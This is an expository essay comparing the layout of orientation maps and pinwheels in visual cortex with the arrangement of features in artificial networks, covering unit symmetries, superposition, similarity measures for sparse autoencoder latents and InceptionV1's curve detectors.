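The gradient ∇*z* measures how fast the arrow changes from one point to the next, so abrupt changes incur a large penalty, and the number η sets its strength. A similar part penalises distortions in the map of the visual field.

The model lowers the cost by learning from one stimulus at a time. Suppose the stimulus is a vertical line just left of the centre of gaze. The activity *e*(*x*) at each cortical point is that point's match divided by the total match over the sheet, which makes the points compete for a fixed amount of activity. The preferences then move a small step towards the stimulus, in proportion to activity:

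$$\Delta z(x) \propto e(x)\,[\,s_z - z(x)\,].$$

Cells in the active patch come to prefer orientations slightly closer to vertical and positions slightly closer to the line. Cells that serve the same position but prefer horizontal lines respond more weakly and change less. Meanwhile, the continuity term pulls every point towards the average of its neighbours. Each step is tiny, and the map forms over a very large number of random stimuli.

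The model develops a typical spacing without having one built in. If the cells start without any orientation preference and σ is small enough, neighbouring points strengthen each other's first weak preferences, while points further apart suppress each other. Patterns of one wavelength, Λ, therefore grow fastest, and Λ becomes the distance at which orientations typically recur.

### The best maps repeat exactly

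For about twenty years, simulations of the elastic net produced maps that looked much like real ones. They also reproduced several of the relations between different maps, but nobody had worked out which layouts had the lowest cost. Keil and Wolf worked this out by writing *z* as a sum of a few waves of length Λ and calculating the cost and stability of each combination.

With the kinds of stimuli that earlier researchers had used, only two layouts were stable. One consists of parallel stripes with no pinwheels, and the other is a square grid with four pinwheels in every Λ-by-Λ area. The grid is the better compromise between coverage and continuity if σ is less than about 0.122Λ, and the stripes are better if σ is greater. Keil and Wolf also tested irregular layouts made from up to 20 waves and found all of them unstable. Allowing the map of the visual field to stretch made little difference.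 In these regimes, then, the best compromise is a map that repeats exactly, unlike the map in the cortex.

They then searched other sets of stimuli. The important quantity was the average of |*s*<sub>z</sub>|<sup>4</sup>, which is large when many stimuli have almost no orientation and a few have an extremely strong one. As this average rises, the best layouts become hexagonal grids and then, if σ is also large enough relative to Λ, irregular maps. But these irregular maps have fewer than two pinwheels in an area of Λ by Λ, well below the number in real cortex. Realistic maps appeared only when the average went to infinity and σ was very large compared with Λ.

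That regime has little to do with the original compromise. The model links σ and η near the point where patterns first form:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\Lambda} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

For σ to equal Λ, for example, η would have to be about 7 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, so the penalty for discontinuity would almost vanish. Keil and Wolf found that in this regime, where each small stimulus activates a widely spread set of cells, suppression between distant parts of the cortex keeps the irregular maps stable.

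Keil and Wolf also found that the realistic irregularity of the earlier simulations probably came from the gaps between the stimuli. Durbin and Mitchison had used only 216 stimuli, probably because computers in 1990 could not handle many more. When Keil and Wolf repeated the simulation with 216 stimuli, the map soon settled with many pinwheels in irregular positions, although it had no typical spacing. With 100,000 or a million stimuli, a clear spacing appeared, but pinwheels kept meeting in pairs and cancelling out, and areas of plain stripes spread across the map.

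A defender of the compromise could reply that development stops before the cortex reaches the best map. But half-finished maps look alike under many cost functions, so a map that stopped developing at that stage would not be evidence for this particular one. A defender could also reply that the elastic net leaves out the eye map. Perhaps the irregularity arises because the orientation map and the eye map constrain each other and cannot both have their ideal layout.

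Reichl, Heide and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I) Symmetry-based Analysis*. They worked out which interactions between an orientation map and an eye map are compatible with the basic symmetries of the cortex, then calculated the best layouts for representative cases. The interactions could keep pinwheels from disappearing, but only in regular grids, with about 3.5 or 5.2 pinwheels per Λ by Λ area. In the second part, *Numerical Studies*, they gave the two maps different wavelengths, as Swindale's measurements would require, and then added further maps. The results were still stripes and grids. Irregular layouts appeared along the way but decayed fairly quickly. These calculations cover particular families of models and can't exclude every possible compromise, but they shift the burden of proof because the simple versions of the theory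 predict a repeating unit.

### Spacing without repetition

The same mathematics shows how a map can have a typical spacing and no exact repeat. Take a sum of waves that all have length Λ but travel in different directions:

$$z(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, e^{i k_j \cdot x}, \qquad |k_j| = \frac{2\pi}{\Lambda}.$$

Here *a*<sub>j</sub> sets the strength and starting point of each wave, and *k*<sub>j</sub> its direction. A single wave gives stripes, and shifting the map by Λ across the stripes leaves it unchanged. Two pairs of opposite waves at right angles can give the square grid, which also repeats exactly. But with four or more waves in evenly spread directions, no single shift realigns them all, so the pattern never repeats. With ten or more, it looks much like a measured map. The spacing stays close to Λ throughout because every wave has that wavelength.

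Afgoustidis (2015), in *Monochromaticity of Orientation Maps in V1 Implies Minimum Variance for Hypercolumn Size*, generated such a map from 100 waves with random strengths. It is hard to distinguish by eye from some real maps. It has no repeating unit, but its averages follow exact laws. Mathematicians have proved that a Λ by Λ square contains π pinwheels on average (about 3.14), though a particular square may contain two or five.

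A random map shows how order is possible without repetition, but the cortex has further order. Real maps contain a range of wavelengths, and in a random map such a range raises the number of pinwheels per squared average spacing. By the same formula, the range in tree shrews, small mammals related to primates, would give about 3.8 instead of 3.14. Keil and Wolf also report that the positions of real pinwheels differ statistically from those in random maps with the same spatial correlations.

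### How many pinwheels?

Pinwheel density is the average number of pinwheels in an area of Λ by Λ. Because it adjusts for column spacing, it can be used to compare species with wide and narrow columns. *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex* (Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues, 2010) compared ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates). Their lineages separated more than 65 million years ago, yet the density was almost identical in all three and within 2 per cent of π. This figure has become a standard target for models, including the one in *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026).

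A map can have a pinwheel density of π and still be regular. In a regular grid whose rows cross at an angle α, the density is 4 sin α, which equals π at about 52 degrees. Kaschube and colleagues' other measurements are therefore just as important. They measured the distances between neighbouring pinwheels and how much the pinwheel count varies between regions of cortex, from one hypercolumn to about thirty in size. These figures also agreed across the three species and did not fit the regular grids that many models produce.

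Kaschube and colleagues proposed that each lineage arrived at the same layout independently, because its cortex wires itself up in a similar way. Inheritance is not an obvious explanation, since the last common ancestor of these animals probably had a neocortex only about 4 millimetres long, divided among several areas, which leaves little room for orientation columns. In a wide class of models, connections that organise themselves through long-range interactions produce the observed statistics, regardless of the models' other details. Keil and Wolf also arrived at long-range suppression when they searched the elastic net model. Both results come from models rather than from measurements of the interactions in a living cortex.

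Cats have since turned out to have a density of 3.09, but the tammar wallaby fits less well. The wallaby is a marsupial, and its ancestors split from those of the other species about 160 million years ago. Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022), in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, imaged six wallabies and found a density of 2.62 ± 0.40 (mean ± standard deviation between animals). This is below π by about three times the standard error of the mean, so the difference is probably real, but the sample is small and the animals were not all imaged in the same region. Two maps from cortex that serves the centre of the visual field had densities of 2.97 and 2.65, while four from the periphery ranged from 1.95 to 2.95.

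The map's layout may explain the low figure. Much of the wallaby's peripheral map consists of long bands that prefer vertical or horizontal lines, with pinwheels only along their edges. These two orientations take up 76 per cent of the area there and 65 per cent in the centre. The models usually treat all orientations equally, so their prediction of a density of π may not apply to the wallaby. If so, π is a regularity of several mammals with fairly balanced maps and need not hold for every map with pinwheels.

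The differences between pinwheel centres and the regions around them don't divide the cortex into bounded parts. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, a 2026 review, describes the centres as more broadly tuned and better suited to textures, while the surrounding regions encode precise edges. But it adds that recent work points to smooth gradients in tuning rather than discrete compartments.

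### A hexagonal grid from the retina?

Paik and Ringach argued in *Retinal origin of orientation maps in visual cortex* (2011) that orientation maps do have a regular grid, which the cortex inherits from the eye. Their theory involves two types of retinal ganglion cell, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. ON cells respond to light in the centre of their receptive fields and OFF cells to darkness there, and each type forms its own array across the retina. When two regular arrays with slightly different spacings or angles overlap, they produce a much coarser regular pattern called a moiré pattern, as two layers of net curtain do. If a cortical cell takes its preferred orientation from the direction between a neighbouring ON and OFF cell, the moiré pattern would become an orientation map.

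The theory predicts that the centres of regions with the same preferred orientation form a hexagonal lattice. Paik and Ringach reported this pattern in monkeys, cats, tree shrews and ferrets. If they are right, the cortex has an underlying repeating unit after all, and the irregularity is noise on top of it.

The retina does not seem regular enough to produce the moiré pattern. Hore and colleagues found that a hexagonal lattice with added noise does not describe the measured arrays, and that cell positions are ordered only over 200 to 350 micrometres, which is far too short a distance. To test whether some other arrangement of ganglion cells could produce a repeating map, *Can retinal ganglion cell dipoles seed iso-orientation domains in the visual cortex?* (2013) examined the directions between ON and OFF neighbours in two arrays from cats and one from a primate. It found no detectable correlation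 between directions at different places. Each array had only about 100 cells, which might have been too few to reveal a correlation, so the study used a statistical model of larger arrays to check how much data the test needs. It concluded that real retinas apparently lack the necessary order.

The hexagonal tendency reported in the cortex, even if real, would not be specific evidence for a retinal origin. *Random wiring, ganglion cell mosaics, and the functional architecture* (2015) points out that many models in which the cortex organises itself also produce hexagonal arrangements, as the elastic net does for some sets of stimuli. It remains open whether the long-range models that match the pinwheel statistics can also reproduce the tendency.

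### Rodents and the number of cells

Rabbits and rodents both have disordered orientation preferences, an arrangement neuroscientists call "salt and pepper". Even squirrels have it, though they rely heavily on vision and their visual cortex otherwise resembles a ferret's. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* reports that the mouse has fewer clusters of eye preference than randomly shuffled maps do, but that the layout of these clusters is unrelated to the map of the visual field.

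Cells in rodent cortex connect preferentially to cells with similar orientation preferences, as they do in cats and monkeys, so random connections don't explain why similar cells are scattered in rodents. Weigand and Cuntz (2020), in *A simple model for detailed visual cortex maps predicts fixed hypercolumn sizes*, think the difference comes from the number of cells. Their model assigns each cell a preferred position and orientation, connects cells with similar preferences, and then places cells with similar connections near each other. Pinwheels form if there are enough cells. In earlier work, they had found that the same rule gives a scattered arrangement when there are too few.

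From published measurements, Weigand and Cuntz estimate that a pinwheel takes up about 30,000 neurons in every species that has them. Data from the cat allow a rough check. Its visual cortex has about 70,000 neurons under each square millimetre, a column spacing of 1.10 millimetres, and 3.09 pinwheels per square of that spacing, which gives about 27,000 neurons per pinwheel. A fixed average is compatible with an irregular map because it doesn't determine where the pinwheels are. Weigand and Cuntz also estimate that a visual cortex with room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels, or around 9 million neurons, will have a salt-and-pepper arrangement.

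Two animals are a hard test of this claim. The agouti, a large South American rodent, has no orientation map, although its visual cortex covers 320 square millimetres according to Schmidt and Wolf. The mouse lemur, the smallest primate, has pinwheels in a visual cortex of only 48 square millimetres. For the threshold to hold, the agouti would need fewer than about 28,000 neurons per square millimetre, well under half the cat's figure, and the mouse lemur more than about 187,000. Jung and colleagues could not obtain cell densities for either species. Area alone clearly doesn't predict which animals have maps, but cell number still might.

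Jung and colleagues favour another predictor, the density of ganglion cells at the centre of the retina divided by the density at its edge. All the species with a ratio below 4 lack pinwheels, including the agouti at 2.9. All those above 7 have them, including the wallaby at 20 and the mouse lemur at 22. Nobody has studied a species in between. Every animal in the low group is also a rodent or a rabbit, so shared ancestry, rather than the ratio, could explain why they lack pinwheels.

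Fruit flies may complicate any explanation that requires a large brain, since a fly's entire brain has far fewer than 9 million neurons. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) used a wiring diagram of the fly's visual system to simulate its responses. In the simulated medulla, one of the fly's main visual regions, cells with similar preferred orientations formed clusters that were visible before smoothing. The smoothed maps also contained points that resembled pinwheels, but smoothing can create false pinwheels, as Polimeni and colleagues showed for optical images of the cortex.

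## What is left of the comparison when a network has no spatial layout?

The measurements of cortical maps all depend on distance. The spacing of columns, the density of pinwheels and the reach of a cell's branches are meaningful only because every cell has a position on the cortical sheet and neighbors around it. A computer also stores the units of a network layer in some order, but in an ordinary layer that order is arbitrary.

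### Reordering the units

Take a network with one hidden layer. A matrix *W*<sub>1</sub> turns the input *x* into one number for each hidden unit, a function σ acts on each number separately, and a second matrix *W*<sub>2</sub> combines the results into the output. Let *P* be a permutation matrix, which puts a list of numbers into a different order. Then

$$(W_2P^\top)\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

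The first step works because σ applies the same function to each number, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The second works because *P*<sup>⊤</sup> undoes *P*. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) gives this equation for all two-layer networks of the kind, and *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) extends it to any number of layers. Swapping units 12 and 700, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10<sup>2567</sup> equivalent orders.

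Ordinary training doesn't favour any of these orders over the others. The starting weights of all the units come from the same random distribution, and the same rule updates them, so every order of the finished units is equally likely. Units 12 and 13 both responding to dates is no more significant than units 12 and 700 doing so. In the cortex, by contrast, two cells that swapped places and kept their connections would need longer fibres, and a camera above the tissue would record a different map.

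### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer allows a more drastic change. As the essay on feature manifolds pointed out, one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices around it without changing what the model does. Suppose a block reads the vector *x* through a matrix *W*<sub>in</sub>, applies σ and writes its result back through *W*<sub>out</sub>. Let *Q* be a rotation, replace *x* by *Qx*, and change the two matrices to match:

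$$(QW_{\text{out}})\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

The block now adds the rotated version of its old result to the rotated stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels before the nonlinear function σ and is applied again after it, so σ's inputs are unchanged.

Transformers also rescale the stream between blocks, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a measure of its length. Rotation doesn't change length, so this step preserves the symmetry. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, uses this symmetry.

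RMSNorm normally multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if these gains stay in place and differ from one another, the only coordinate changes that preserve the network's function are reorderings and changes of sign. Rotating the coordinates freely requires first moving the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices. LayerNorm, an older operation, needs similar rewriting because it subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction.

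If the weights are adjusted to match, the units of a hidden layer can be reordered without changing the model's function or any unit's responses, so the function determines the individual units but not their positions. The residual stream can also be rotated without changing the function, but this replaces each coordinate with a blend of all the old ones, so the function doesn't determine the individual coordinates.

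### Units can be meaningful without having neighbours

The difference comes from the nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair counterclockwise by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation doesn't cancel because ReLU acts only along the axes of the individual units.

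Olah calls such axes a privileged basis and compares them to the bytes of a computer's memory. Processors have operations that work on whole bytes, so programmers tend to keep one thing in each byte. Activation functions similarly make a network's features more likely to line up with single units, although many units still respond to several unrelated things.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) give a geometric reason why single units are likely places to find a feature. The inputs to two ReLU units can fall into four quadrants. ReLU leaves the quadrant where both inputs are positive unchanged and maps the quadrant where both are negative to zero. In each of the other two, one unit outputs zero, so the other has to carry all the remaining information. Single units are not the best places to find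 features, however, since in an early layer of an image network, directions that Klindt and colleagues found by clustering the activations were easier to interpret, by their automated measure, than the units themselves.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a stronger result about pairs of networks. Suppose that a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's values into the other's just before the nonlinear step of one layer, and that another such map does the same just before the nonlinear step of the next layer. Then every unit whose nonlinearity matters for the task must have a counterpart in the other network that is identical except for scale. This is because a ReLU unit's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove or create a kink. The theorem matches individual units across networks regardless of their order within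 a layer, so it does not define which units are neighbours.

In transformers, the theorem covers the units inside each block but not the coordinates of the residual stream, though those coordinates are slightly special too. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models from six families. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, using the responses to 627 sentences, and then repeated the comparison after a random rotation. The rotation lowered the average correlation between matched coordinates only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but the drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models they tested. The best rotation they found gave a much higher correlation than the original axes did.

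The preference for certain axes is compatible with the rotation symmetry, because the symmetry concerns what a finished model computes and the preference grows mostly during training. In pairs of models trained from different random starts, it rose from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. Their procedure ignores the order of the coordinates, so even a strong preference would not have revealed a layout.

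### Room for every combination

Losing the sheet also removes the problem that made cortical maps so complicated, which was how to fit several properties into two dimensions. The position and orientation of a short line fit into four dimensions without a break:

$$(x,\; y,\; \cos 2\theta,\; \sin 2\theta).$$

The first two coordinates give the position. The other two place the orientation θ on a circle, with the angle doubled as in the cortical maps. Lines at 1 and 179 degrees become (0.999, 0.035) and (0.999, −0.035), only 0.07 apart, while lines at right angles are 2 apart, the greatest possible distance.

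Every combination of position and orientation has its own point in this space, and similar combinations lie close together. *General representation of collective neural dynamics with columnar modularity* uses a five-dimensional version for the elastic net. The fifth coordinate is eye preference, and a factor *q* scales the two orientation coordinates by the strength of the orientation preference. The model's cortical sheet has to fold through this space, but a network whose activation space has thousands of dimensions can represent the space directly. An activation space of 4,000 dimensions could hold 2,000 circles, all at right angles to one another.

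We should therefore not expect pinwheels, fractures or irregular bands in an ordinary network, because it lacks the pressure that theorists use to explain them. Their absence would not be evidence for or against order in the network's features.

### Features that interfere

Networks have a crowding problem of their own, because features in superposition interfere with one another. Suppose the activation vector *a* is a sum of unit-length feature directions *d*<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by the feature's strength *z*<sub>i</sub>. Reading feature *j* along its own direction gives

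$$a\cdot d_j = z_j + \sum_{i\neq j} z_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference from the other active features.

A result that goes back to Lloyd Welch's work on signals in 1974 limits how small the overlaps can be. With *m* directions in *n* dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between two of them is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this overlap is 0.03. One other active feature adds an error of about 3 per cent of its strength. With 100 others of equal strength and random signs, the error grows to about 30 per cent of one feature's strength.

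Combinations of properties compete for area in the cortex, while features in a network compete for angle, and only some of the overlaps matter. Two features that are never active together can have similar directions without harm, because at any moment at least one of them has zero strength. The network may also read a feature along a different direction from the one it writes. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes this point about SAEs, showing that the angles between decoder directions need not have the same structure as the actual cross-talk between latents.

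De Varda and colleagues think the slight preference for certain axes may be a compromise between these demands. Concentrating a feature in a few units could reduce interference, while spreading features out makes room for more of them. They found that a few coordinates carry an unusually large share of the weight when reading out linguistic properties, but they did not test whether this reduces interference.

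### One exact tiling

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images before transformers, contain a repeating unit that matches the ice-cube drawing better than any cortex does. Each filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every location in the image, and its outputs across all locations form a channel. A layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, has 1,728 filter weights. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it can apply those same weights at 50,176 locations, and each location has the same 64 channels.

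This is weight sharing, and it matches Hubel's idea that development would need only the plan for one block and an instruction to copy it. But here the designer supplies that instruction, and training adjusts a single set of weights. The copies are identical whatever values those weights take, so the repetition is not evidence that networks learn repeating units on their own.

The tiling doesn't pass all four tests either. Whether the 64 channels include every orientation depends on what the filters have learned. There are no borders between locations, since each filter in the next layer reads from several adjacent locations.

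A convolutional layer thus has a layout only for position. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that rearranging the positions within a filter changes what the network does, whereas the order of the channels is arbitrary, as it is for other hidden units. In cortical terms, the layer has a perfectly regular map of the visual field but no orientation map.

Transformers share weights in the same way along a text. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how the same components update the residual stream at every token position. A feature available at the third token is therefore available at the three-hundredth. Attention moves information to each position from all the earlier ones, so the positions are not isolated from one another.

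Computer vision already uses the word "hypercolumn", borrowed from neuroscience, for something that builds on this tiling. Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014), in *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization*, define the hypercolumn at a pixel as the activations of all the units above it, in every layer, stacked into one vector. Early layers locate an edge precisely but don't distinguish a horse's leg from a tree trunk, while late layers make that distinction but locate the edge less precisely, so Hariharan and colleagues combined the two. In practice they used a few layers, and one of their examples has 256 + 384 + 4,096 = 4,736 numbers per pixel.

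The last 4,096 of these come from a layer that summarises the whole region around an object, so they are the same for every pixel in that region. This hypercolumn is a stack of processing stages over one point, whereas Hubel and Wiesel's is a full set of values of one property. Hariharan and colleagues used hypercolumns to refine the object outlines of an existing system and also adjusted its bounding boxes, which together raised the system's accuracy score from 49.7 to 52.8. A redesigned system with a larger network reached 60.0. These gains show that the stack describes a pixel well, but they don't show whether features come in modules.

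### Which features are neighbours?

To describe a map within a single location or token position, a researcher has to choose a substitute for distance. There are four main candidates.

The easiest measure to compute is the angle between two feature directions, usually given as its cosine, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. For SAE latents, it requires only the decoder's weights. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two latents with a high cosine write in similar directions, but may not be active on the same tokens or affect each other.

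Co-activation compares when two latents are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define it as

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over many inputs. The value is 1 if the two activations are always in proportion and 0 if the latents are never active together.

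Connection weights show how strongly one feature can feed another. For two latents in successive layers, one can measure the overlap between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use weights in a related way to work out which output tokens a latent promotes. In their tests, switching off a latent changed the score of the predicted token more than switching off a control latent did in 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and layer.

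Researchers can compare the causal effects of two latents directly by switching off each one in turn, recording how the model's output changes, and comparing the two changes. This requires a separate intervention for each latent on many inputs, so it takes far more compute than calculating a cosine.

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that angle and co-activation can disagree completely, even if the SAE reproduces every activation perfectly. Their two constructions fit into one small example. Latents A and B write in the same direction, but A is active when a signal is weak and B when it is strong. Latent C writes in a perpendicular direction and is active exactly when A is. On four inputs, their activations are:

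| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A's nearest neighbour by angle is B, with a cosine of 1, while C is unrelated to A, with a cosine of 0. The co-activation scores are the reverse, 1 for A and C and 0 for A and B. A researcher looking for a boundary would put it between {A, B} and C using angle, but between {A, C} and B using co-activation.

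Causal similarity may not match either measure. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, if the rest of the network is linear, the causal similarity of two latents equals their co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their directions *after* the later layers have transformed them. It is 0 for A and B, but for A and C it can be anything from −1 to 1, depending on the later layers. In another of their examples, two latents write in directions only about 11 degrees apart, but the later layers discard the part that the directions have in common. If the two are ever active together, their effects are opposite by this measure.

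The measures also disagree in real models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, took nine latents from SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days of the week and temperatures, and tested which measures of similarity would recover the three groups. Cosine failed, and so did the ordinary correlation between activation strengths. One form of co-activation succeeded, as did a statistical model that estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after removing the influence of all the others. That model also treats a strong negative link as evidence that two latents are related, because latents for different values of one property may exclude each other. Two latents can therefore be close by this measure and as far apart as possible by plain co-activation. Nine hand-picked latents are a small test,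 but cosine failed even on this easy case.

Other results give more support to cosine similarity. *Position* matched latents from two separately trained SAEs and found that a language model often gave nearly identical descriptions to pairs with very similar directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.657 between how closely latents matched known target directions and how specific the effect of removing them was. Angle is therefore informative, but it accounts for less than half of the variation in this specificity. One reason is that a latent can have the right direction but almost never become active, because the encoder usually selects another latent first.

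Distances can even change while the network's function stays the same. With ReLU, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, or split a unit into two copies and divide its outgoing weights between them. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in networks with one hidden layer. They found that even when two networks compute exactly the same function, the pattern of similarities among one network's responses to different inputs can be almost unrelated to the pattern in the other. This ambiguity grows with the number of spare units. Under certain conditions, it disappears if one picks the version of the network with the smallest weights.

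The choice of measure also creates a risk of circular reasoning. A neuroscientist measures the distance between cells with a ruler and their preferred orientations with an electrode, so finding that nearby cells prefer similar orientations is a discovery. But if an interpretability researcher defines neighbours as features that are active together, neighbours will be active together by definition. To show that a network contains a map, the researcher needs to measure distance independently of the property that varies with it.

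## Do trained networks repeat the same set of features?

A researcher can test for completeness and repetition without measuring distances between features. The tests need only a property with a known range of values, such as the orientation of a curve, and a way to check which of those values the network has features for. Image models are the easiest models to start with because the researcher can draw a test picture for every orientation.

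### Ten curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that classifies photographs. In mixed3b, one of its early layers, ten units respond to curved lines and edges. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as detectors for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each with its own preferred orientation. Because an arch turned upside down is a different curve, a complete set has to span 360 degrees, rather than the 180 that is enough for straight lines.

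To test the set, Olah and colleagues took photographs that excite one detector and rotated them. As the first detector's response faded, the detector for the next orientation began to respond. They concluded that the ten detectors together cover the full circle.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied the same units more closely and found that they covered orientations unevenly. They tested the ten units on artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Plotted around a circle, the responses left two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Ten evenly spaced detectors would leave no gaps, because they would be 36 degrees apart and a detector's response fades to about zero only when a curve is roughly 45 degrees off. Cammarata and colleagues suggested that "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, help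 to fill the gaps.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used SAEs to look for the missing orientations. The SAE for mixed3b had eight latents for every unit and covered only the branch of the layer where curve detectors are concentrated. Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves and plotted each latent's response, in standard deviations, against the curve's orientation. Some latents closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to several of the orientations that no single unit had covered.

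Gorton supports the claim of better coverage with a chart of some of the new detectors, but does not report how many new detectors there are or what share of the 360 degrees was covered before and after. The set of curve features is therefore more complete than the set of curve units, but nobody has shown that it is complete.

One double curve unit split mainly into three latents, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was an error by the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on using many latents at once. The strongest response of the double-curve latent shrank and those of the single-curve latents grew, as expected if the unit holds two curve features in superposition. But this also means that a family's apparent members depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Restricting the SAE to one branch may also have hidden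 some features. When Gorton later trained an SAE on the whole layer, many features were spread over several branches, and even the most concentrated had only about 80 per cent of its positive weights in the branch studied first.

### Weights that rotate with the features

The curve detectors are so similar that rotating an image has nearly the same effect as swapping the detectors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this property equivariance and define it by

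$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x).$$

Here *x* is an image patch and *f*(*x*) is the list of the ten detectors' responses. On the left, *g* rotates the patch by a multiple of 36 degrees. On the right, it moves every response the same number of places along the list. The equation holds only approximately for the curve detectors, and some other families lack some of the rotated versions.

The same symmetry appears in the weights between layers. If *T* rotates every feature by the same angle, then the weight from feature *a* to feature *b* is about the same as the weight between their rotated versions:

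$$W_{a\to b} \approx W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

For example, a curve detector in mixed3b is excited by earlier detectors with the same orientation and inhibited by those with the opposite orientation. The excitatory weights lie along the curve, and they rotate with the detector's preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues picked four detectors at right angles to each other because their weights were unusually clean, so the typical case is messier.

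Anyone who understands how one curve detector works largely understands the others, which is the practical benefit Hubel and Wiesel expected from the hypercolumn. Olah and colleagues compare this repetition to finding the same function many times in a program's code. They also warn that one member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which a researcher who studied only the other members would miss.

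To check that they weren't imagining the families, the researchers trained a second network in which they built half the units as sets of 16 rotated copies. They did not tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. Even so, its mixed3b layer developed counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and parting fur.

A later theorem partly explains the symmetry in ordinary networks. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that if a network's overall function is equivariant, the same function can be computed with weights that make each layer equivariant. The proof assumes that the function determines the weights, apart from harmless changes such as reordering units. The theorem fits mirror images better than rotations. A mirrored photograph of a dog looks normal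 but an upside-down one is unusual, so training does little to make the network treat every rotation alike. Consistent with this, Olah and colleagues found that rotated families become less prominent in the middle layers of InceptionV1, while mirrored pairs become common. The rotated families in the early layers need another explanation, perhaps that edges and curves occur at every angle even in upright photographs.

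### One set or many?

InceptionV1's ten curve detectors recur at every position in the image, but only because of weight sharing. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, is a better test of whether training produces repetition. Olah and colleagues report that the first layer of such a network, trained on a visual task, learns the same edge-like filters repeatedly at different positions, orientations and scales. The network has learned the kind of repetition that Hubel and Wiesel described, although Olah and colleagues don't report whether every position gets every orientation.

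InceptionV1 also has curve detectors in four successive layers, but they differ from layer to layer. Detectors in the first two of these layers respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in the third, mixed3b, do not. Cammarata and colleagues think many of the detectors in the fourth layer are really object detectors. One that seemed to respond to upward curves turned out to respond to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle.

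The weights that combine curve detectors are a better example of repetition. One pattern of weights combines detectors for small curves into a detector for small circles, and nearly the same pattern in later layers combines detectors for large curves into a detector for large circles.

The network also repeats orientation across different kinds of feature, with families of rotated detectors for lines, edges, and boundaries between fine and coarse texture. These families have cycles of different lengths, because a line looks the same after rotating 180 degrees and some cross-hatched textures look the same after 90.

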